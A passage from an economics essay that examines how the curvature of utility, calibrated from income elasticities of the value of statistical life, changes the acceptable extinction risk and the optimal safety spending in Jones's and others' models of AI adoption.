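V = [(1 − β)·c^(1−σ) + β·π^((1−σ)/(1−α))·W^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ)),

where β is the weight on the future, π is the chance of surviving the year and W is next year's lifetime utility for a survivor. Death has a utility of zero, and α is below one.

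These preferences are homothetic, which means that doubling consumption in every year doubles lifetime utility. It also doubles the utility gained from better odds of survival, but leaves the utility of an extra dollar unchanged. VSL therefore doubles too, and

ε = 1

for any σ and α. An elasticity of one would no longer imply a γ of 0.83, because people could value their lives in proportion to income and still be as reluctant to shift consumption as σ = 2 implies. But this would rescue 2 only as a description of saving. The value of life would no longer outpace income, as Hall and Jones predict.

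A σ above one also creates a technical problem. With σ at 2, V is a weighted harmonic mean of this year's consumption and the value of the future, so it is zero if either one is zero. At the highest age anyone can reach, death is certain, so the future is worth zero and lifetime utility is zero too. That makes lifetime utility zero the year before, and so on back to birth. *A Comment on Two Recent Contributions on the Value of Life* (2016) also concludes that, for any plausible mortality rates, the only solution is zero utility everywhere.

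Even a two-period model produces strange choices. Bommier and colleagues consider someone who divides their wealth between the present and a second period they may not live to see. With σ = 2 and α = 0.83, roughly what a life-year ratio of 6 requires, and no interest or discounting, their formula implies that a person with an even chance of survival saves 89 percent of their wealth, and a person with a one-in-ten chance saves 99.9 percent. Both would be better off saving half, whether or not they survived.

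Cordoba and Ripoll avoid such behaviour by adding a health term that declines with age, but Bommier and colleagues object that better health must then lower utility. According to *Recursive Preferences and the Value of Life. Theory and Application to Epidemics* (2024), homothetic preferences of this kind require both σ and α to be below one, which rules out σ = 2. Finance papers usually set α above one, which in the homothetic version makes death better than life and VSL negative.

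Bommier and colleagues prefer risk-sensitive preferences, which keep the ordinary flow utility, with its intercept and γ, and add a parameter k for aversion to gambles over lifetime utility. They build on Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, who worked out which preferences of this general type never lead people to choose an option that is worse in every circumstance. When the yearly risk of death is small, the model implies approximately

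ε = γ + e^(kV)/v.

This is the standard formula when k is zero. A positive k makes the second term larger, so a given elasticity implies a lower γ. For example, when e^(kV) is 2, the OECD's elasticity of 1.11 implies a γ of 0.78 instead of 0.94. Investors' caution may then come from k rather than γ. But a higher k also raises the predicted elasticity of VSL, so the model doesn't resolve Kaplow's puzzle.

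A positive k has some independent support. Few people buy annuities, which pay an income for life, although the standard model suggests many should. In the model of Bommier and colleagues, risk-averse people worry about dying early, so they spend more while young and prefer savings they can leave to their heirs.

Separating the parameters also makes them harder to measure. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) note that preferences of this type include a preference for learning a gamble's outcome early or late, which can be confused with attitudes to risk and time. A high σ also conflicts with the evidence on labour supply, much as a high γ does. Chetty reports Susanto Basu and Miles Kimball's result that a high σ fits labour supply only if consumption and work are strongly linked or past consumption affects how much people enjoy consumption today.

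### Letting the intercept change

The standard function gives everyone the same intercept. Richer people may have a higher one because they enjoy better health or live in safer places. Let a be the percentage change in flow utility, through the intercept alone, when income rises by one percent. The formula becomes

ε = γ + 1/v + a.

A positive a makes the puzzle worse, because a given elasticity then implies an even lower γ. For γ = 2 to fit an elasticity of 1, a would have to be about −1.17. Each one percent of income growth adds only 0.17 percent to flow utility through extra consumption, so with this a it would lower flow utility by one percent overall. If growth left flow utility unchanged, ε would equal γ, so a changing intercept can reconcile γ = 2 with the VSL evidence only if growth makes people worse off.

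Better health could also make consumption itself more enjoyable. Suppose the better health that comes with each 1 percent rise in income raises marginal utility at a given level of consumption by h percent. If total flow utility rises with income as before, the formula becomes ε = γ + 1/v − h. Lowering the elasticity from 2.17 to 1 requires an h of 1.17. Someone with twice the income would have to get about 2.25 times as much utility from an extra dollar at the same level of consumption, because of better health alone.

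Health differences seem far too small for that, and it isn't clear that h is positive. Hall and Jones remark that sick people may enjoy ordinary consumption less but get more from a personal assistant or a comfortable hotel. In their own function, they assume that health doesn't affect the marginal utility of consumption. In *Mortality Risk, Insurance, and the Value of Life*, Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif (2018) allow for uncertain health when they value longer lives, but that alone doesn't settle the sign of h.

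New products can't explain the low estimates either, because their effect should be strongest in comparisons between dates, and those give higher elasticities than comparisons between people.

Hall and Jones also mention a function with diminishing returns to additional years of life. If lifetime utility is proportional to the square root of life expectancy, for example, an extra year is worth half as much at the same flow utility. Refitting the intercept to the same VSL then halves the 1/v term, from 0.17 to 0.08. The γ term doesn't change, so the elasticity still exceeds γ.

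### Could the VSL data be wrong?

VSL studies may underestimate the income elasticity. If a quarter of the variation in recorded income is random error or temporary fluctuation, the estimate will be about a quarter too low. The table shows how much of the variation would have to be noise to reconcile two typical estimates with each utility function.

| Estimated elasticity | Noise needed if γ = 1 | Noise needed if γ = 2 |
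|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (American wage studies) | 53% | 75% |
| 1.1 (comparisons between countries) | 6% | 49% |

Noise of around 50 percent is conceivable in the pooled American studies, because their average incomes differ little, but not in GDP per person across countries, where the real differences are enormous. Random error can therefore reconcile log utility with both estimates, but not γ = 2. Systematic errors, such as studying unusually well-paid workers in poor countries, could bias the cross-country figure further.

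Workers' choice of jobs is another possible source of error. It could raise or lower the estimated elasticity, depending on whether people who mind danger less are more common among poorer or richer workers. In Taiwan, the correction for job choice lowered the elasticity, although it has its own problems. There is no general reason to expect better corrections to favour γ = 2.

### How to tell the explanations apart

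| Explanation | Could γ still be about 2? | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible hours | Only if people use most extra income to work less | How VSL and hours change after an inheritance |
| Spending commitments | For small, sudden shocks but not in the long run | Whether people with mortgages avoid small gambles more than similar people without them |
| Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences | Only for saving, and the model then breaks down | Whether the elasticity is one at every income |
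| Risk-sensitive preferences | No | Whether people who value their lives more buy fewer annuities |
| Changing intercept | Only if growth makes life worse | How well-being varies with income |
| Health raises marginal utility | Only if the effect is very large | How much people would pay to have more money when ill |
| Errors in income | Within countries, but hardly between them | VSL studies linked to decades of earnings records |

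Spending commitments seem the most convincing explanation for high risk aversion, because they fit both the evidence on work and the VSL evidence across countries. They also leave the long-run γ close to one.

Better income data offer the best chance of reconciling the VSL evidence with a higher γ. If studies that tracked lifetime earnings found an elasticity of about 2.2, the low estimates would look like a measurement problem and γ = 2 would fit. The American study that estimated the elasticity at different levels of pay from a single dataset is a small step in that direction. Its mean elasticity of 1.44 implies a γ of about 1.3, which is higher than pooled wage studies suggest but still closer to 1 (log utility) than to 2.

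## What the evidence implies for AI risk models

The VSL evidence suggests a utility curvature near 1, with a wide margin of error, while models of AI risk mostly use 2 or more. In the best-known of these models, lowering the curvature from 2 to the central cross-country estimate raises the acceptable risk of human extinction from about 5 percent to nearly 50 percent.

### From health spending to AI

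Hall and Jones used their utility function to work out how much a richer country should spend on staying alive. In *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016), a planner uses the same function to divide scientists between looking for ideas that raise consumption and looking for ideas that save lives.

Scientists keep moving into life-saving research as incomes grow if γ exceeds 1 + β, where β is the percentage fall in the death rate from one percent more spending on health and safety. Below that threshold, they move towards consumption research instead. In the 2013 draft, Jones puts β at no more than about 0.3, so γ has to exceed roughly 1.3. With γ between 1.5 and 2, consumption grows at only 33 to 79 percent of the rate it could reach. At a life-year ratio of 6, a γ of 1.3 corresponds to an income elasticity of VSL of about 1.5, close to the top of the OECD's confidence interval. The slowdown in consumption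 growth therefore requires a higher elasticity than most VSL studies find.

The draft discusses that evidence, which Jones calls "surprisingly difficult to come by." It cites Viscusi and Aldy's low estimate and the two wage studies that Hall and Jones had used as support. But the draft's numerical example uses a γ of 2.70 and a life-year ratio of 3.5, which imply an elasticity of almost 3. Jones means the example as an illustration and chose γ to match facts about growth and research.

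*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) keeps the utility function but omits the discussion of how VSL varies with income. Jones concentrates on γ ≥ 1 because macroeconomists usually do.

In the paper's simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, and each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. The planner should keep using AI until the life-year ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10. Under log utility, the ratio takes 40 years to rise from 6 to 10, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent.

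The result is sensitive to the yearly risk as well as to curvature. If that risk is 2 percent, the planner should stop when the ratio reaches 5. The ratio is already 6, so at that risk AI is too dangerous to use at all, even under log utility.

### The cutoff formula

A richer model in the same paper replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society can adopt AI, which either kills everyone at once or raises growth to 10 percent forever. Otherwise it continues to grow at 2 percent. The risk cutoff δ* is the extinction risk at which the two options are equally good:

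δ* = 1 − U(2%)/U(10%).

U(g) is total discounted utility per person when consumption grows at rate g. With today's consumption set to 1,

U(g) = ū/D − 1/[(γ − 1)(D + (γ − 1)g)],

where D is the effective discount rate. Jones sets D at 2 percent. Half of that is mortality, and the other half is impatience minus the birth rate. For log utility, the formula becomes U(g) = ū/D + g/D².

With γ = 2 and v = 6, the intercept is 7. If people lived at the ceiling of utility from the start, total utility would be 7/0.02, or 350. The total is 325 with 2 percent growth and 341.7 with 10 percent growth. The ratio is 0.951, so δ* is 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise the total only from 325 to 350, which would justify a risk of 7.1 percent.

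Jones reports cutoffs of 35 percent when γ is 1.01, 4.9 percent when it is 2 and 1.9 percent when it is 3. If AI delivers infinite consumption immediately, the cutoffs are 93, 7.1 and 2.6 percent.

### From measured elasticities to acceptable risk

In 2025, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the choice of curvature when he discussed Jones's later paper on safety spending at the National Bureau of Economic Research's Summer Institute. (His slides are dated 2023, but the paper they discuss is from 2025.) His range of 0.3 to 0.8 for γ comes from VSL elasticities of 0.5 to 1. That elasticity range is low even for the four sources on his slide, since all of Costa and Kahn's estimates fall outside it.

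The table shows how lower curvature would change the risk cutoff, using the formula and parameters above. The slides don't include this calculation. The bottom row reproduces published results, but the other cutoffs are new calculations that neither Jones nor Lashkari has reported.

| Income elasticity of VSL | Implied γ | Risk cutoff δ* | δ* if AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (bottom of the OECD's interval) | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
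| 1.00 | 0.83 | 80% | 100% |
| 1.11 (OECD's central estimate) | 0.94 | 46% | 68% |
| 1.17 (log utility) | 1 | 36% | 59% |
| 1.55 (top of the OECD's interval) | 1.38 | 13% | 36% |
| 2.17 | 2 | 4.9% | 29% |

A cutoff of 100 percent means that the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. This happens in the third column whenever γ is 0.8 or less. Consumption growth of 10 percent then raises utility by at least 2 percent a year in the long run, which is enough to offset discounting, so the discounted utility of later years does not shrink toward zero and its sum is infinite. Lashkari's whole range for γ is at or below 0.8.

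These 100 percent entries depend on 10 percent growth lasting forever, which no economy can sustain, so it would be a mistake to read them as advice. The other entries are more useful, and they show how precise the evidence would have to be. The OECD's confidence interval for the elasticity corresponds to cutoffs from 13 to 100 percent. Even a small increase in the elasticity, from 1.00 to log utility's 1.17, more than halves the cutoff.

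Uncertainty about the life-year ratio also has a large effect on how much risk the planner should take, even though the ratio hardly affects the elasticity a function predicts. With the elasticity held at 1.11, raising the ratio from 4 to 10 raises the implied γ from 0.86 to 1.01 and lowers the cutoff from 75 percent to 26 percent.

A lower discount rate widens the gap between the cutoffs. When the effective rate falls from 4 percent to 1 percent, the cutoff rises from 27 to 72 percent under the OECD's central estimate but falls from 5.7 to 3.5 percent under γ = 2. Lower discounting gives more weight to distant years, when consumption is enormous if AI succeeds. That extra consumption adds a lot to utility under the OECD estimate, which implies no ceiling on utility, but almost nothing under γ = 2, which implies one.

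These figures describe an average American, but extinction would kill everyone. Jones notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble because they have more to gain from growth. For someone who consumes a quarter as much as the average American, the cutoff is 42 percent under log utility and 21 percent with γ = 2. The caution usually associated with γ = 2 therefore comes partly from calibrating the model to a rich country, although the γ = 2 function is least reliable at low consumption.

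A planner who is unsure about γ also cannot average the cutoffs. Suppose γ is equally likely to be 0.94 or 2, and both utility functions have the same utility and marginal utility today. Averaging total utility gives a cutoff of 32 percent, compared with 25 percent from averaging the two cutoffs. The less curved function counts for more because it assigns a larger utility gain to the success of AI. If there were any chance that γ was 0.7, average utility would be infinite and the cutoff would be 100 percent.

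### Extrapolating to a much richer world

VSL studies cover incomes only up to roughly the current American level, but under 10 percent growth, consumption doubles in 7 years and reaches 55 times today's level in 40. The studies therefore can't show whether utility has a ceiling at those higher levels.

Suppose that log utility is exactly right up to some multiple of today's American consumption, and that anything beyond that point adds nothing. The model then gives these cutoffs:

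| Consumption at which utility stops rising | Risk cutoff δ* |
|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 2% |
| 10 times today's | 12% |
| 55 times today's | 20% |
| Never | 36% |

The four functions give the same value for a year of life at every income up to twice the American average, so no existing VSL study could tell them apart. Yet the first implies even more caution than γ = 2 does. Someone can therefore accept all the evidence for log utility and still consistently reject a cutoff of 36 percent.

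A sudden stop is artificial, but some slowing is plausible. It is hard to picture what a person would do with 55 times the average American's consumption, at least if the extra money only bought more of what is already on sale.

New products could have the opposite effect by raising the upper bound on utility. Trammell suggests that someone with unlimited quantities of the goods sold in London in 1500 would be worse off than someone with a large enough quantity of the goods sold there in 2025. If so, a γ of 2 could be right for any given set of products and still understate the value of growth.

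Trammell also tries to measure past growth in utility without assuming a particular utility curve. VSL is the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the marginal utility of a dollar, so if interest rates show how fast marginal utility has fallen, growth in VSL can be converted into growth in utility. From 1940 to 2024, VSL in current dollars rose about 131-fold and safe bonds returned 19.65 times the original investment. Dividing 131 by 19.65 makes the utility of life 6.7 times as high as in 1940, if people don't discount the future. A 2 percent discount rate raises the figure to 36. A conventional calculation from log utility and real consumption gives 1.9.

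These figures have the same problem, because they join an official VSL to earlier wage estimates. Even without that problem, fast growth in the past would not be evidence against a ceiling on utility. Under γ = 2 with a fixed set of products, utility today would be about 3.5 times its 1940 level, because Americans in 1940 were much closer to the point where life is no better than death, but it could rise by at most another sixth from today's level.

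### Jones's case against low curvature

Jones has a different reason for rejecting γ of 1 or less. Utility then has no upper bound, so infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain annihilation to get it. Jones finds this unappealing. Almost everyone would reject that conclusion, which is a respectable reason to doubt the utility function. But the conclusion depends on infinite consumption as much as on the function's curvature, and Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that output can't physically become infinite in finite time.

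The next table shows the results for a temporary boom instead of endless rapid growth. Consumption grows by 10 percent a year for 10 or 40 years and by 2 percent a year afterwards, so people keep what they have gained.

| Curvature γ | 10-year boom | 40-year boom | Permanent boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 61% | 100% |
| 0.83 | 12% | 33% | 80% |
| 0.94 | 10% | 27% | 46% |
| 1 (log) | 9% | 24% | 36% |
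| 2 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 4.9% |

After a ten-year boom, consumption is 2.7 times as high as today. The cutoff for log utility is then less than three times the cutoff for γ = 2, compared with more than seven times for a permanent boom. Low curvature no longer implies that near-certain extinction is acceptable. It still implies a high tolerance for risk, since few people would accept a 10 percent chance of extinction in return for a decade of very fast growth.

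That reluctance may have little to do with the curvature of utility. The model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would justify a lower cutoff. Lashkari raises the same doubt and adds that people may dislike gambles with unknown odds. VSL studies can't settle either question, because they measure what people pay to reduce small, fairly familiar risks to themselves.

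The higher values of γ estimated from saving and financial markets also support a low cutoff less strongly than they appear to. They have other explanations, and Trammell points out that choices involving no risk to life can't show how fast utility itself grows. An investor's caution reflects the value of one extra dollar relative to another, but the cutoff depends on how a richer life compares with death.

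### Lives saved by AI

Curvature matters much less if AI also makes people live longer. In the last column of the first table, AI cuts mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With γ = 2, the cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 percent.

Most of that 29 percent comes from lower mortality rather than higher consumption. Halving mortality reduces the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes the future worth a third more even if nobody becomes richer. For a one-third gain, a planner should accept up to a 25 percent risk of losing everything. As γ rises, the cutoff falls towards 25 percent but not below it. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as in the same units, so the diminishing value of consumption doesn't reduce the gain from longer lives.

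In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases the case for speed mainly on the benefit of longer lives. He counts only people who already exist, most of whom will die of other causes without better medicine, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. The curvature in these models applies to quality-adjusted years of life, so each additional year can be worth less than the one before. Even so, high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting in the models. Evidence on how VSL varies with income has little bearing on that result. Evidence on whether people value their hundredth extra year as much as their first would be more useful.

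A small background risk of extinction has a similar effect. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) criticises models in which standing still is perfectly safe, as it is in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction every year without AI, and that AI removes this risk if it goes well. The cutoff then nearly doubles for γ = 2, from 4.9 to 9.6 percent, but rises only from 36 to 40 percent under log utility.

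### Has the value of life grown as predicted?

The calibrations seem to offer another test. Hall and Jones used a VSL of $3 million in 2000, and Jones used $10 million in 2023. Consumer prices rose by about 77 percent in between, so the earlier figure is worth about $5.3 million in 2023 dollars. Non-health consumption per person grew by about 1.1 percent a year, or 29 percent overall. The γ = 2 function predicts a 2023 VSL of about $9 million, and log utility predicts about $7 million.

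The apparent success of γ = 2 comes from Hall and Jones's low starting point. The $6.2 million that the EPA used at the time is about $11 million in 2023 dollars, before any growth in real incomes, so $10 million would be a slight fall.

Jones's calibrations have changed in ways that income can't explain. In 2013, Jones valued a year of life at $125,000, with consumption at $36,000. In 2023, the figures were $250,000 and $40,000. Income could explain this change only if the income elasticity of the value of life were between 6 and 7. The value rose because economists have come to use higher estimates of VSL, so the increase isn't evidence about the curvature of utility.

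### Paying for safety

The choice of γ has much less effect on how much society should spend on making AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that AI will arrive regardless and derives the optimal share of income, s, to spend on reducing the risk:

s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (extinction risk) × (value of remaining life).

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent. The value of remaining life is about 180 years of consumption, taken directly from a VSL of $10 million. The calculation doesn't require an estimate of what life would be worth to people 55 times richer than today, which is where γ has most of its effect in the adoption model.

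In the baseline, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years and that spending could eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. Jones varies most of the assumptions but always keeps γ at 2, even in 10 million simulations with randomly chosen parameters. Solving the baseline equation with other values of γ shows how optimal spending depends on it.

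| Change to the baseline | Optimal spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (γ = 2) | 15.8 |
| γ = 0.5 | 19 |
| γ = 1 | 18 |
| γ = 3 | 14 |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2 |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9 |

The rows for γ = 0.5, 1 and 3 are new calculations, and the others are Jones's. Raising γ from 0.5 to 3 lowers optimal spending by about a quarter and lowers the adoption cutoff from 100 percent to 1.9 percent.

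Higher curvature reduces optimal spending on safety here, although it is usually associated with more caution. With today's value of life held fixed, γ affects only the utility lost by giving up consumption now, and a large cut loses more utility when curvature is higher. Including AI-driven growth strengthens the pattern slightly. If consumption grows by 10 percent a year, a rough calculation that adds the benefit to survivors' lives gives optimal spending of about 22 percent of GDP under log utility and 17 percent with γ = 2.

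How well the spending works is a far bigger uncertainty. Lashkari contrasts two of Jones's calculations. The back-of-the-envelope one assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and implies spending of about $1,000 per person. The baseline model implies nearly $14,000, because effectiveness at the optimum is about 0.28. Lashkari puts question marks beside the 0.01, and nobody has data that would justify either number. In a third of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend is zero, generally because the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Optimal spending still averages 8.1 percent of GDP across all the simulations.

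### How other models choose curvature

Other work on AI risk also takes γ from convention or does without it. Growiec and Prettner use a γ above 1, which they defend as a realistic level of risk aversion. They find that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce extinction risk and might prefer not to develop AI if the risk can't be eliminated. This result is overturned only if utility has no upper bound, a case they describe as counterfactual.

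The cross-country VSL evidence gives some reason to reverse those labels, at least near present incomes, and the choice of calibration matters more in their setting than in Jones's. They expect growth to approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. With 20 percent growth and Jones's other parameters, the OECD's central elasticity gives a cutoff of 76 percent, while γ = 2 gives 5.9 percent. Their finding that safety is worth large sums is more secure. They report that it holds even without a ceiling, consistent with the spending model above.

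Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on a rising value of life in a different way, arguing that faster growth can make humanity safer overall, partly because richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. Willingness to pay rises with income at any positive elasticity, but rises as a share of income only if the elasticity is above one. At the OECD's elasticity of 1.11, that share would grow slowly. Trammell's doubts about whether growth must increase concern for safety also apply to their paper.

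An Effective Altruism Forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, tests how well Jones's results hold under more realistic assumptions. In the simplest model, the economy stops growing when AI is switched off. If it can still grow by 2 percent a year, near-log utility justifies 15 years of AI use instead of 37, and γ = 2 justifies none. The post also considers a six-month pause that makes AI 5 or 10 percent less risky per year. The pause is worthwhile only when curvature is low, because otherwise the planner doesn't use AI for long enough afterward to benefit much from the lower risk.

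*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) avoids the problem by never converting lives into consumption. It examines whether a regulator can limit both the monthly risk of losing control of AI and the delay to its development. In one scenario, a slower path with more safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan assumes diminishing returns to those services, using a square-root function that resembles a γ of 0.5, but applies this assumption only to compare one month's services with another's.

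Readers still have to decide whether the safer path is worth the sacrifice, but γ hardly affects that decision. Both paths lead to the same advanced AI, so a planner with low curvature has even more reason to survive until it arrives. Curvature matters again if the remaining 8 percent risk can't be reduced and the only choice is to accept it or forgo the technology. At 10 percent growth, a planner with γ = 2 would forgo the technology, while one with log utility would accept the risk.
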